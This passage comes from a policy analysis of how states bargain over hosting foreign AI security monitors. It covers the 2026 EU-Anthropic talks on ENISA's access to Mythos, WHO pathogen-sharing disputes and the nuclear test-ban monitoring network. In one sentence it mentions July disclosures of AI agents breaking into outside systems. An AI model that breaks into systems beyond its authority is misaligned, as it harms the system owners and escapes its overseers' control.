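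Stauffacher proposes a narrow binding core of international rules to meet this objection. It would set common limits only on extreme risks. He models it on the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on extra requirements for the largest banks and otherwise kept control of their own banking rules. But someone would still have to judge whether a particular AI project had exceeded those limits, and a government could accept the limits but object to a foreign AI system making that judgement.

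### Unequal status

States are reluctant to accept restrictions on a technology when the countries proposing them already have it. Stauffacher warns that most nations will reject a binding agreement that looks like "pulling up the ladder". These nations also have reason to doubt promises of help. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, partly in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Many in the Global South believe this help has been inadequate.

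Stauffacher, who discloses that he prepared his paper with help from Anthropic's Claude, responds by proposing a trade. The limits would depend on what an AI system can do, so they would apply equally to American, Chinese and European models. Other countries would receive funded access to computing power and open models early in the agreement, rather than just a promise of it.

Even under equal limits, monitoring would be unequal. A host would open its networks to a foreign system, but the home state would probably not let the host install a similar system in its own networks, and few hosts would have one. Hosts could instead ask for a share in oversight or something else of value in return.

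### A deal must also pass at home

The bargaining model in the previous section treated the host as having a single set of preferences. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the American political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other, but each also needs approval at home from groups such as legislators, ministries or interest groups. Putnam called the agreements that would win this approval a "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

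A small win-set makes agreement less likely, but it can help a negotiator get better terms. In the earlier example, the host would pay up to $1.5 billion a year and the provider needed at least $1 billion. If the host's parliament refused to approve more than $1.2 billion, the provider would have to accept a price between $1 billion and $1.2 billion. If parliament's limit were $0.9 billion, there would be no deal. The provider would find it hard to tell a real limit from a bluff, and the host's negotiators might misjudge what parliament would accept.

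President Clinton faced this problem with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. He signed it in 1996, but the US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. All senators were present for the vote on 13 October 1999, so the treaty needed 67 votes. It received 48, with 51 against. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might one day need to test its own weapons. These arguments were mostly about verification and military strength, and only partly about foreign authority. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states, including the United States, ratify it, so the Senate's refusal held up the agreement for everybody.

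The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations mainly on grounds of democratic control. These World Health Organization (WHO) regulations set out how countries prepare for and respond to disease outbreaks. The amendments would bind every member state that did not object by 19 July 2025. The day before the deadline, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio rejected them in a joint statement published by the American health department (HHS). They wanted the American people to decide health policy, "not unelected global actors". Italy also rejected the amendments, 9colonne reports.

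Kennedy also claimed incorrectly that the WHO would be able to order lockdowns. The regulations define the WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice, and the United States had itself proposed 13 amendments in 2022, according to FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025). A British minister gave a similar assurance in UK Parliament's *International Health Regulations amendments* (2025).

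Kennedy argued more convincingly that countries would find many of the amendments hard to resist in practice, though he conceded that these were non-binding. Ayelet Berman, a specialist in global health law, told FactCheck.org that his claim about lockdowns was wrong, but she agreed that a government that ignored the WHO's advice could face international scrutiny and a political backlash. An AI security system that could only report might exert the same kind of pressure. Once it had publicly reported a dangerous data centre, a minister might find it very difficult to leave the centre running, even if the law allowed it.

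How a government consents also matters. The test ban treaty needed Senate approval, whereas the health amendments would take effect if a government did nothing. Consent by silence makes an agreement easier to adopt, but also easier for opponents to portray as imposed by foreigners. Hosts that let software updates take effect unless they object can expect the same complaint.

An agreement can still be rejected or challenged after a government accepts it. In 2010, the European Parliament vetoed a deal on sharing bank data with the United States after governments had agreed to it. DW reports that after Kenya's government accepted one of the American health agreements, activists concerned about data privacy challenged it in court. Such checks can give voters some control over a foreign system, provided that legislators and courts can see the terms and refuse them. They are a much weaker answer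 to the democratic objection if a government keeps the agreement secret.

### How Indonesia bargained with virus samples

A government may also claim sovereignty to get better terms. *Navigating the policy landscape* recounts that countries had shared influenza viruses openly since 1952 through a WHO network that tracked new strains. In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu, which had hit the country hard. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and the WHO acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified samples without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia complained that developing countries supplied viruses for free and companies in rich countries turned them into products that the suppliers could not afford, as Fidler (2008) explains in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*.

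Indonesia based its claim on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which lets states control access to genetic resources in their territory. Fidler thought the convention was a poor fit because it was meant to help countries conserve and benefit from resources they had looked after, whereas bird flu had spread to Indonesia and everyone wanted to get rid of it. The United States argued that the revised health regulations required countries to share samples without conditions. But the regulations required states to provide "public health information" and did not expressly mention samples. They also did not come into force until June 2007, so no treaty clearly obliged Indonesia to share when it first refused.

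Indonesia had H5N1 virus samples that others badly needed, and it won concessions even though its legal argument was open to doubt. In May 2007, WHO members recognised states' sovereign rights over their biological resources and asked the WHO to set up a vaccine stockpile and draft new terms for sharing viruses. Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*. A 2011 WHO framework required manufacturers to agree to provide benefits, such as vaccines, in return for influenza samples. *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* traces some of the framework's inspiration to Indonesia's experience.

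The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, would extend this kind of exchange to other diseases. The resolution adopting it reaffirms states' rights over their biological resources, and no state can sign the agreement until members adopt an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (WHO, 2025). Participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they were producing, according to MyJoyOnline. A fixed share of production was one of the developing countries' main requests (Global Health Centre, *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, 2025).

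Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and WHO members gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two proposals before them in July. Under the African countries' model, the countries that supply pathogens would keep control of samples and raw data, and users would accept binding obligations early. The European Union would instead connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with different ways of gaining access. The EU and other industrialised countries have warned that strict contracts from the earliest stages of research could slow science and encourage users to avoid the system.

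In September, the EU's negotiator said that "ideological polarisation" over access threatened to derail the agreement (Cullinan, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*, 2026). When talks resumed in November, Indonesia, speaking for a group of mostly developing countries, said they did not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic (UA.News). That round ended on 13 November with the annex unfinished and the wider terms still unsettled, almost twenty years after Indonesia's refusal. Members reported significant progress and planned three more sessions before May 2027 (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026).

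A state can bargain by restricting access only while others cannot get what they need elsewhere. In 2016, Brazilian law restricted access to samples of the Zika virus. Negotiating over them became pointless once the virus reached Puerto Rico and American researchers could collect their own, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*. The United States now also seeks samples through separate agreements. ProPublica found that some countries have promised to start sharing them within five days of an American request. The State Department says it needs the data to improve health in those countries and to keep Americans safe.

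For AI security systems, the nearest equivalent to a virus sample is evidence of a new attack. The first country attacked would have logs that developers elsewhere wanted to study, and it could ask for early access to new defences in return for sharing them. But this advantage might not last, because the same attack could hit another country within hours. Withholding the logs would also leave other countries exposed, just as withholding virus samples did.

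### Binding oneself as an act of sovereignty

Supporters of international agreements often reply to all these objections that a state exercises its sovereignty when it makes a binding promise. The classic authority is a 1923 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice. In 1921, Germany had refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship carrying munitions to Poland, pass through the Kiel Canal. The Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany, but Germany argued that its neutrality in the war between Poland and Russia justified the refusal. The court ruled against Germany. It accepted that a treaty could restrict how a state used its sovereign rights, but held that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty".

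The argument that a state can consent to a treaty without losing sovereignty works well when the state can realistically say no. A government that invites a foreign monitor into its networks, limits what the monitor may read and keeps the right to remove it is no less sovereign after signing. But Germany accepted the Treaty of Versailles under the threat of renewed war. Modern treaty law voids a treaty obtained through an unlawful threat or use of force, but it does not clearly protect a state that signs under economic pressure.

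The United States cut aid to African countries before offering them new health agreements. According to Health Policy Watch, a draft for Zambia would have required it to supply information on dangerous pathogens for 25 years, although the agreement itself would last only five. Zimbabwe called its proposed deal "lopsided" and turned down $367 million over five years. Even a poor country can sometimes refuse, but a government that depends more heavily on the money might feel unable to. A state under constant cyberattack could feel similarly unable to refuse terms set by the only supplier of an effective defence.

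Even so, weak states may have more to lose from having no common rules. MyJoyOnline reports that Zimbabwe's government spokesman contrasted the American offer with the WHO's planned system for sharing benefits fairly. He objected to Zimbabwe making a promise alone to a much stronger country, and favoured one that would bind many countries and the companies that used their data. Small states that want AI security systems could likewise negotiate a standard contract together. Suppliers and their home states could still try to divide them by making separate offers, as Washington has with its health agreements.

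## The 2026 talks between the European Union, Anthropic and Washington

The European Union (EU) needed about five months to get its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to a single Anthropic model that finds flaws in software, even though the EU bargains for 27 countries and should be harder to ignore than Zambia or Zimbabwe. By then Anthropic had launched a better version, which ENISA did not receive. The talks are probably the best-documented negotiation so far over an AI security system built abroad, although neither side has published the final terms. The system was of the least intrusive kind, a lent model that only finds threats.

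### From April to September

In early April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. About 50 partners took part at first, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and most were American companies. Information Age reports that the only governments with access before June were those of the United States and Britain. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model.

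European officials soon asked for access too. On 11 May, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the EU's executive had held four or five meetings with Anthropic. The meetings had not yet led to access. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) adds that Washington was opposing wider access on security grounds. European banks, many of which run old software, were among the most worried. Finance ministers and the European Central Bank also demanded access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*.

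At the end of May, Commission officials went to San Francisco to press their case. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026), citing unnamed sources, dates the visit to 28 May. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 2 June, the company announced that it was expanding the programme to about 150 more organisations.

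ENISA had only an offer of access, although some of the press treated the standoff as over. The agency's spokesperson said the two sides were still agreeing on the conditions. A few days later, an ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access. The EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

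Washington then interrupted the talks in June by ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Mythos 5, the Preview's successor, and of Fable 5, the version for the general public. Washington had lifted the order by 7 July, but foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). On 10 September, just over 100 days after the offer, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA did not receive Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched on 1 September, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

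In July, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that ENISA and other European authorities had already gained restricted access, which conflicts with this sequence. He may have counted the offer as access, or ENISA may have used the older Preview for a time. The September date is safer for Mythos 5 because the Commission gave it on the record.

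### What the parties were bargaining over

ENISA's spokesperson confirmed that the conditions were under negotiation, but most of the details come from anonymous sources, and some are guesswork by journalists.

| Question | What the public knows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model? | ENISA may. Anthropic requires every new Glasswing member to meet its security requirements. | On the record, from the Commission and Anthropic |
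| Which version? | Mythos 5, without 5.1 | On the record, from the Commission |
| What could Anthropic see inside EU systems? | The parties were still discussing this in June. The outcome is unknown. | Unnamed sources |
| On which systems may ENISA use it? | The type and scope of access caused months of argument. Nobody has named the systems. | Business Standard, without a named source; the rest is conjecture |
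| May ENISA share findings with member states? | Unknown | Conjecture by The Next Web |
| Does ENISA pay? | Unknown. Glasswing has a price list. | The Next Web, without a named source |

The Financial Times made public the question of what Anthropic could see, and heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* relays what the newspaper's sources said. This is a mild form of the exposure problem that Coe and Vaynman described. The model has to read a program's code to look for flaws in it. Glasswing members can reach Mythos through Anthropic's own service or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so unless a contract provides otherwise, the code and any flaws in it pass through computers that an American company runs.

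Both sides had good reasons for their positions. Mythos can write working attacks as well as find weaknesses, so Anthropic would want to notice if a thief or a careless employee misused ENISA's account. ENISA would want to keep outsiders from seeing a list of unrepaired weaknesses in European systems. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández cites a source close to the talks who said the priority was a framework for "secure access" on the European side. This suggests that Anthropic also doubted how well the Europeans could protect the model, though the source did not put it that way.

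The parties could have narrowed the disagreement by starting with open-source software. Its code is already public, so Anthropic would learn nothing secret by processing it, and only newly discovered flaws would need protection. The Commission has separately chosen critical open-source software as the first target for AI-assisted repairs. It is not publicly known whether ENISA's agreement is limited to open-source software.

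Rules for sharing Mythos's findings are hard to settle because a flaw in a widely used program threatens all 27 member states. Europe would gain little from access to Mythos if ENISA could not tell national agencies about such a flaw, but telling all of them would require Anthropic to trust 27 governments to keep it secret until it was repaired. The Next Web expected member states to want the findings for their national agencies, and the financial sector to push for direct access instead of relying on ENISA.

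Price was probably a minor issue. Glasswing members pay $25 for every million tokens, or word fragments, that the model reads, and $125 for every million it writes. Reading ten million tokens of code once would cost $250. A thorough search would cost more because it takes many passes and produces a lot of text, but probably not enough for an EU agency to spend the summer arguing over the price.

### What each side could threaten or offer

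In May, OpenAI improved the EU's alternative to a deal with Anthropic. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission offering a model with abilities similar to those of Anthropic's. The offer covered European governments, businesses and the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. It also included security briefings by OpenAI's engineers.

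Anthropic made its own offer about three weeks later, so competition from OpenAI may have helped. But Anthropic was admitting organisations from many countries that same week, after several weeks of work with its existing partners and the American government. It might have included ENISA whatever OpenAI did.

By September, ENISA also had OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). This made it easier for the EU to wait for Mythos than it had been in April. But a second American supplier offers little protection against the American government, which can restrict both companies.

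Only a European model would remove that risk. During the talks, the French bank BNP Paribas expanded its partnership with Mistral, a Paris developer, to prepare for AI-powered attacks. Mistral was still far behind the American companies, so turning to it instead was a weak threat in 2026. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 July 2026, estimated that Europe would need hundreds of billions of euros to develop its own frontier AI. The EU research programmes it cited for AI in cybersecurity amounted to €200 million, at most a thousandth of that. At the end of November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was still warning that foreign suppliers would "decide what we get", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*.

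The EU may not have needed a model as good as Mythos. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament in May that companies were successfully repairing their software with less sophisticated models. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If Anthropic was right, the EU's alternatives were improving, and it had less reason to accept poor terms quickly.

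Finding more flaws may also do little for organisations that are slow to fix the ones they already know about. In an ENISA survey, 45% of companies that manage IT services for others took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). ENISA expects advanced AI to shift the bottleneck from finding flaws to sorting and fixing them. In the earlier bargaining model, the damage that Mythos prevents therefore depends partly on how much organisations spend on fixing flaws, which has nothing to do with Anthropic.

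#### The AI Act

The Commission also had a legal threat, though a clumsy one. Since 2 August, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most capable general-purpose models. It can request information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require safety measures, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Regnier had said in May that the Commission would use these powers to get access to Mythos if necessary.

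The Act gives European regulators some power to compel an American company to share a model that is on the European market, although The Next Web wrote in June that it gave them none. Developers dispute whether the rules apply before a model's launch. Anthropic could have argued that a model provided only to a few vetted partners was not yet on the market, but that argument became weaker once those partners included European companies.

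Even a clear legal right would have given the EU only part of what it wanted. The Act lets the Commission examine a model for risks, but it does not entitle ENISA to use the model every day to search for flaws in Europe's power grids and hospitals. Banning Mythos would also have taken a defensive tool away from the Europeans who already had it, so a fine, which would have hurt only the company, was the more credible threat.

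ENISA received Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the powers took effect, so the threat may have worked. But there is no public sign of a formal demand, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement". BDM places ENISA's tests under Article 55 of the Act, which is doubtful because that article lists developers' duties, and the Commission's power to evaluate models is in Article 92. In October, the Commission sent requests for information about security risks and possible copyright violations to more than 30 AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Таралеж's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки*. These requests followed the agent incidents and were separate from ENISA's access.

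A government's power to punish developers can also make them less willing to work with it. Bertuzzi reports that leading developers have preferred to have UK AISI evaluate their models because it cannot regulate them. Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, which mainly gives technical help, whereas OpenAI's offer included the AI Office. Anthropic may have chosen ENISA to help Europe's defenders without giving evidence to the AI Office, its regulator, but it has not said so. ENISA was also the natural choice for a programme about securing software.

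#### The action plan

The Commission's answer to unequal access is a document it calls a Blueprint, which it promised in the July action plan. It would set out how developers can grant European organisations access to models with advanced cyber abilities. The Commission wants it to include:

- criteria for different kinds of user, such as public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and researchers
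- security conditions that users must meet
- early notice from developers of planned access programmes
- steps to take if a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access

The Blueprint will create no new duties for developers. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* notes that the Commission proposed no legislation alongside the plan, and critics cited by Bertuzzi similarly complained that it offered paperwork instead of power. Common criteria could still strengthen the EU's negotiating position. Developers now choose their trusted users in Europe country by country and company by company, and would find it harder to play them off against each other if they all asked for the same conditions. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, told the European Parliament in July that the Blueprint would matter for "the choice of the trusted users",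 according to White, in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

The Commission will also explore buying access jointly with member states, which would give it something to offer in the talks. It promised the Blueprint for the last quarter of 2026 and does not appear to have published it by early December.

One negotiation cannot establish which of these pressures mattered most. Between May and September, OpenAI made its offer, Anthropic widened its programme, Washington blocked and then restored foreign access, and the Commission gained its new powers. The July disclosures about agents breaking into outside systems made access seem more urgent. Any of these could have sped up the talks or delayed them. The case is better evidence of how a deal can stall even when both sides welcome the offer, which in this case took more than three months to become a working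 service.

### Why Anthropic could not promise lasting access

Anthropic could promise ENISA computing capacity, technical support and notice before ending the service for its own reasons, but it could not promise that American law would continue to allow the service. When a government forbids a company to perform a contract, the company has to obey, and contracts often excuse it from liability. Even if Anthropic had agreed to pay compensation, the money would not have protected European networks while the model was unavailable.

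This limit became obvious in June, when Anthropic had to block foreign users on Washington's orders within weeks of offering ENISA access. In July, Donny Greenberg, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, told the European Parliament that the company was working with the American government on a "sustainable framework" to make access more predictable, but he could not offer such a framework himself. The Dutch member Dirk Gotink concluded that the transatlantic partnership might be less solid than Europeans had assumed.

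Washington therefore had great influence over a deal it did not have to sign. It could delay ENISA's access without giving the EU anything in return, and it had less need than Anthropic to keep European customers happy. Its own agencies got a better arrangement. Information Age reports that President Trump signed an order on 2 June asking American developers to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before wider release. Cooperation is voluntary, but a developer that needs export permission has a strong reason to agree.

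To make the promise firmer, the EU would need a commitment from the American government, such as an export licence for named European agencies or an agreement between governments. The Commission said in June that it was intensifying its discussions with Washington and other partners about powerful models, but no American commitment to ENISA is public. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that on 1 December Hungary's technology minister called for the EU to push for an international agreement on AI safety. Hungary had earlier proposed mandatory independent evaluators inside leading AI companies. Such evaluators might tell Europeans more about new models, but their presence would not oblige Washington to let Europeans use those models.

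Keeping its options open also has drawbacks for the United States. Each interruption strengthens the European case for spending on a substitute and leaves allied networks less protected in the meantime.

### Why access to one version soon loses value

When Anthropic made its offer in late May, Glasswing members were using Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 replaced it in June, and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, nine days before the Commission announced ENISA's access. ENISA received Mythos 5, so the parties evidently updated the deal once after the offer, but they did not update it again for Mythos 5.1.

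As a rough rule, if a new version appears every T months and access takes D months to obtain, a host that negotiated for one fixed version will start about D/T versions behind. New versions of Mythos appeared roughly every two and a half months, and ENISA waited about five months for access, so a grant limited to the Preview would have left it two versions behind. The switch to Mythos 5 reduced the gap to one.

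An older version is still useful. If Mythos 5 finds a flaw in a European ministry's own software, the repair is worth just as much after a new version comes out. The older version loses value faster for widely used software, because partners with a newer model will often find the same flaws first. Attackers may also obtain a model that finds flaws the older version missed. And if ENISA wants to know how dangerous the best models have become, tests of an older model can mislead it. Newsbomb reports that Anthropic announced at the start of December that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the mathematical problems underlying two new encryption standards. Testing Mythos 5 might not have revealed that ability.

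The EU could ask for a successor clause, which would give ENISA each new version when other trusted governments receive it, so the EU wouldn't have to negotiate again every few months. Anthropic would have reason to hesitate, because it would be promising to lend models whose dangers it had not yet measured. It might accept a softer clause that let it withhold a version for a limited time if it stated a safety reason. Under either clause, Washington could still stop a delivery.

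ENISA would also need the right to keep running the version it had approved while it checked the next one, so Anthropic would have to keep the older model available.

### Britain, Australia and other allies

Britain got access much earlier than the EU. UK AISI was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, and The Next Web reports that British financial institutions gained access before ENISA. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, told Schaefer that UK AISI had a "proven track record", while the EU's AI Office was an "unknown quantity". He thought Anthropic might be seeking the best outside testers while limiting leaks and bureaucracy.

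A Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard cites one unnamed person who said that UK AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 either. If that is right, Anthropic was not singling out the EU, and Britain's early access and good working relationship gave it no lasting right to new versions.

Australia's experience was closer to the EU's than it first appears. In April, Anthropic reportedly briefed Australian agencies on Mythos without letting them use it. In June, it included the Australian government and Australian companies in the expansion of Project Glasswing. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that also defends government networks, welcomed the decision. No public dispute over terms followed, but that does not prove that Australia got a quicker or better deal. ENISA was also due to join in June but waited until September, and neither Anthropic nor the Directorate said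 in the announcement when Australia would start using the model, on which systems or under what conditions.

Even less is known about Japan and India. Both were on a list of countries where organisations were to gain access, which the Financial Times attributed to one person familiar with the matter. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces 14 of the countries' names, including Canada, New Zealand and South Korea. The user in Japan or India might therefore be a company rather than the government. Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

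Seven of the 14 countries, including France and Germany, belong to the EU. If the list is accurate, organisations in those seven were in line for the model while the EU's agency was still negotiating. An operator that already had access would have less reason to support the Commission in holding out for better common terms.

The comparison helps to test the claim that Europe waited because its regulators frightened developers. Australia and Japan have no equivalent of the AI Act's powers over advanced models, yet their governments did not have Mythos before June either. Closeness to Washington does not explain the pattern on its own, since Australia is one of America's closest intelligence partners. UK AISI's experience in testing advanced models fits better, though four or five governments are too few to rule out other causes. The Commission plans to support an EU centre for evaluating AI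 models, including their cyber abilities, in 2027.

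## Letting a foreign system operate on national territory

ENISA can stop using Mythos 5 without removing anything from Europe's networks. A government that hosts a foreign monitor inside its own networks has more to undo if it changes its mind, and more to agree beforehand. The monitor runs day and night, its makers may need to enter the building where it runs, and neighbouring countries may object to its presence. The host's consent has to cover at least six matters:

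- scope: which networks the system may read, and whether it may only report threats or also block them
- duration: how long it may stay, and what happens at the end of the term
- operators: whether the host's own staff run it or foreigners do
- legal immunities: whether foreign staff and equipment are exempt from the host's courts, searches and taxes
- first sight of results: whether the host learns of a threat before anybody else
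- exit: how the host can end the arrangement, and what the developer must leave behind or delete

The written terms matter more because, as Kurosaki explains, states disagree about when entering another country's computers is unlawful. No public agreement settles all six matters for an advanced AI monitor, but governments have settled most of them for earthquake sensors, visiting cyber teams and customs officers.

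### The nuclear test ban's monitoring network

The most complete model is the International Monitoring System, which detects nuclear explosions for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty is still not in force, so a preparatory commission in Vienna runs the network provisionally. Both the commission and the future organisation are abbreviated as CTBTO.

The finished network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and about 90% of these facilities already work, according to the CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*. Of the stations, 170 record tremors in the ground, 80 sample the air for radioactivity, 60 detect low-frequency sound in the atmosphere and 11 detect sound in the oceans. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

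Under the treaty text published by the CTBTO (2023), the organisation's secretariat has authority over the network, but each host owns and operates its own stations. A facility agreement is a contract between the organisation and one host that puts this division into practice and sets the legal status of the stations and of the people who visit them. The two sides start from the CTBTO's model, the *Draft Agreement/Arrangement* (2022).

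| Matter | Terms in the model agreement |
|---|---|
| Scope | Appendices list the facilities and the work planned at each. Both sides must agree to add or remove one. |
| Duration | The agreement lasts until the two sides conclude a new one under the treaty. |
| Operators | The host tests, runs and maintains the station. It can refuse individual members of a visiting team. |
| Equipment | The host can inspect what a team brings in. It owns permanently installed equipment from the moment it enters the country. |
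| Immunities | The United Nations convention on privileges and immunities applies to the organisation's staff and experts. The organisation pays no direct taxes or customs duties. |
| Results | The host sends the station's data to Vienna. Each side gives the other its data and official reports on the work. |
| Disputes | The two sides consult, and either may then ask the commission for advice and help. |
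| Exit | There is no termination clause. |

The rule on equipment would apply only partly to AI. Once a seismometer is installed, the host can run it for years with little help from the manufacturer. A host that owned an AI monitor's servers and logs would still depend on the developer for the model, which would gradually miss more attacks without updates.

The model agreement also allows data to reach Vienna either directly from the station or through the host's national data centre, where the host's own experts can look at them first. The route matters less than it would for an AI monitor, because the treaty gives every member state equal access to all the data, raw and processed. The secretariat analyses the data but may not state whether a country has broken the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' commentary *Article IV*.

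Equal access to the data was of little use to countries that could not interpret it, which led to one of the main disputes over the network in 1995 and 1996. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations from the UN's disarmament research institute, recounts that the United States wanted the Vienna data centre to list the events it detected and leave all interpretation to governments. Only a few governments had the technology to do that promptly. Most of the others wanted reports that at least screened out obvious earthquakes, and Germany, a US ally, sided with them. In May 1996 the United States accepted a compromise in which the centre would screen the data by standard criteria, filter them further at each country's request and provide some technical help. A small country that hosts an AI monitor could face the same difficulty, because a ministry with only a few analysts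 could make little use of a right to see every log entry.

Local operation has a serious weakness, because an operator that controls a station can interrupt its data just when other countries most want them. An interruption in August 2019 showed this weakness, whatever its cause. After an explosion at a Russian naval test range near Nyonoksa released radioactivity, at least four Russian air-sampling stations stopped sending data, although Russia had a facility agreement in force since 2006. The operators of two of them reported communication problems, while a Russian deputy foreign minister said that supplying the data was voluntary. Some of the stations soon resumed and sent the missing measurements.

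### Why hosts accepted the stations

UNIDIR reports that some governments worried about the expense and inconvenience of the stations, or about having one close to a sensitive site, while others were keen to host one because it would bring their scientists into international research.

The treaty dealt with the expense by making the organisation pay to build, run and connect most stations. A government that pays for construction itself can deduct the cost from its membership dues, up to half of each year's bill. The 120 auxiliary seismic stations get less support, mainly for upgrades and sending data, because most already belonged to national or academic networks. The system also had benefits unrelated to nuclear weapons, such as tsunami warnings and information after accidents like the one at Fukushima (Global Issues, *CTBTO’s Verification System Thwarts Nuclear Tests*, 2016).

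Secrets were easier to protect than they would be with AI. Under the treaty, checks must be as unintrusive as possible, and a government may shield sensitive installations and information unrelated to nuclear tests. The instruments also reveal little else. A seismometer can record an explosion thousands of kilometres away without revealing anything about the documents in the building next to it. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the network makes detection likely while exposing few secrets.

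The same negotiators found on-site inspections far harder to agree on. China, India, Israel and Pakistan wanted them only as a last resort, and Israel feared that hostile neighbours would use them to get into its sensitive facilities. An advanced AI monitor is more like a visiting inspector than a seismometer, since it can read many kinds of information and draw conclusions that nobody asked for. The test-ban network is therefore more useful as a model for writing the contract than as evidence of how readily governments would sign it.

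Countries have been slow to sign hosting agreements even for seismometers. According to the CTBTO's *Facility Agreements*, 42 hosts had agreements in force in 2026, and nine more had signed agreements that were not yet in force. The other 38, including the United States, China, Germany and Japan, had not signed. Israel signed in 2004, but its agreement took effect only in 2014. India withdrew its stations from the plan in June 1996, after deciding not to join the treaty.

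About 90% of the facilities work, but only about 55% are in countries with agreements in force, so at least a third of the network must operate without one. This suggests that a cooperative host can manage without an agreement when the equipment has a narrow purpose and the host's own staff run it. The lack of agreed legal terms still causes problems. The CTBTO's *Update to National Implementation Measures* (2022) records that the organisation had paid about $6.75 million in taxes and customs duties by the end of 2021. When it asked for repayment, some governments replied that their law gave them no basis for it. Immunities also vary, since Israel's agreement, unlike nearly all the others, does not apply the UN convention.

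### American cyber teams in partners' networks

The closest existing practice to a foreign AI monitor is the "hunt forward" mission, in which a team from US Cyber Command searches a partner country's networks for intruders. The US ran about five of these missions in 2018, according to MeriTalk's *CYBERCOM Working 25 Hunt Forward Missions This Year* (2024). Rudd, who commands Cyber Command, put the total at more than 100 deployments to over 30 countries in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), with more than two dozen missions in 2025. Known hosts include Lithuania, Latvia, Canada, Zambia and Albania. Albania invited a team after attacks in 2022 that it blamed on Iran.

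Cyber Command describes the missions as strictly defensive and says its teams go only where a government has invited them. The teams look for intruders and leave the partner to remove whatever they find, so on the scale used earlier they find and report but do not block or act. The visits are also short, and the mission to Lithuania that ended in May 2022 lasted three months. A host can therefore treat each invitation as a trial, which is much harder with a system that the host's staff come to rely on.

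The host gets an expert search of its networks, and the United States gets an early look at the tools that Russian, Chinese or Iranian hackers use, sometimes before they appear on American networks. SecurityWeek reported that the missions had led to the publication of more than 90 samples of malicious software, which lets security companies elsewhere block them.

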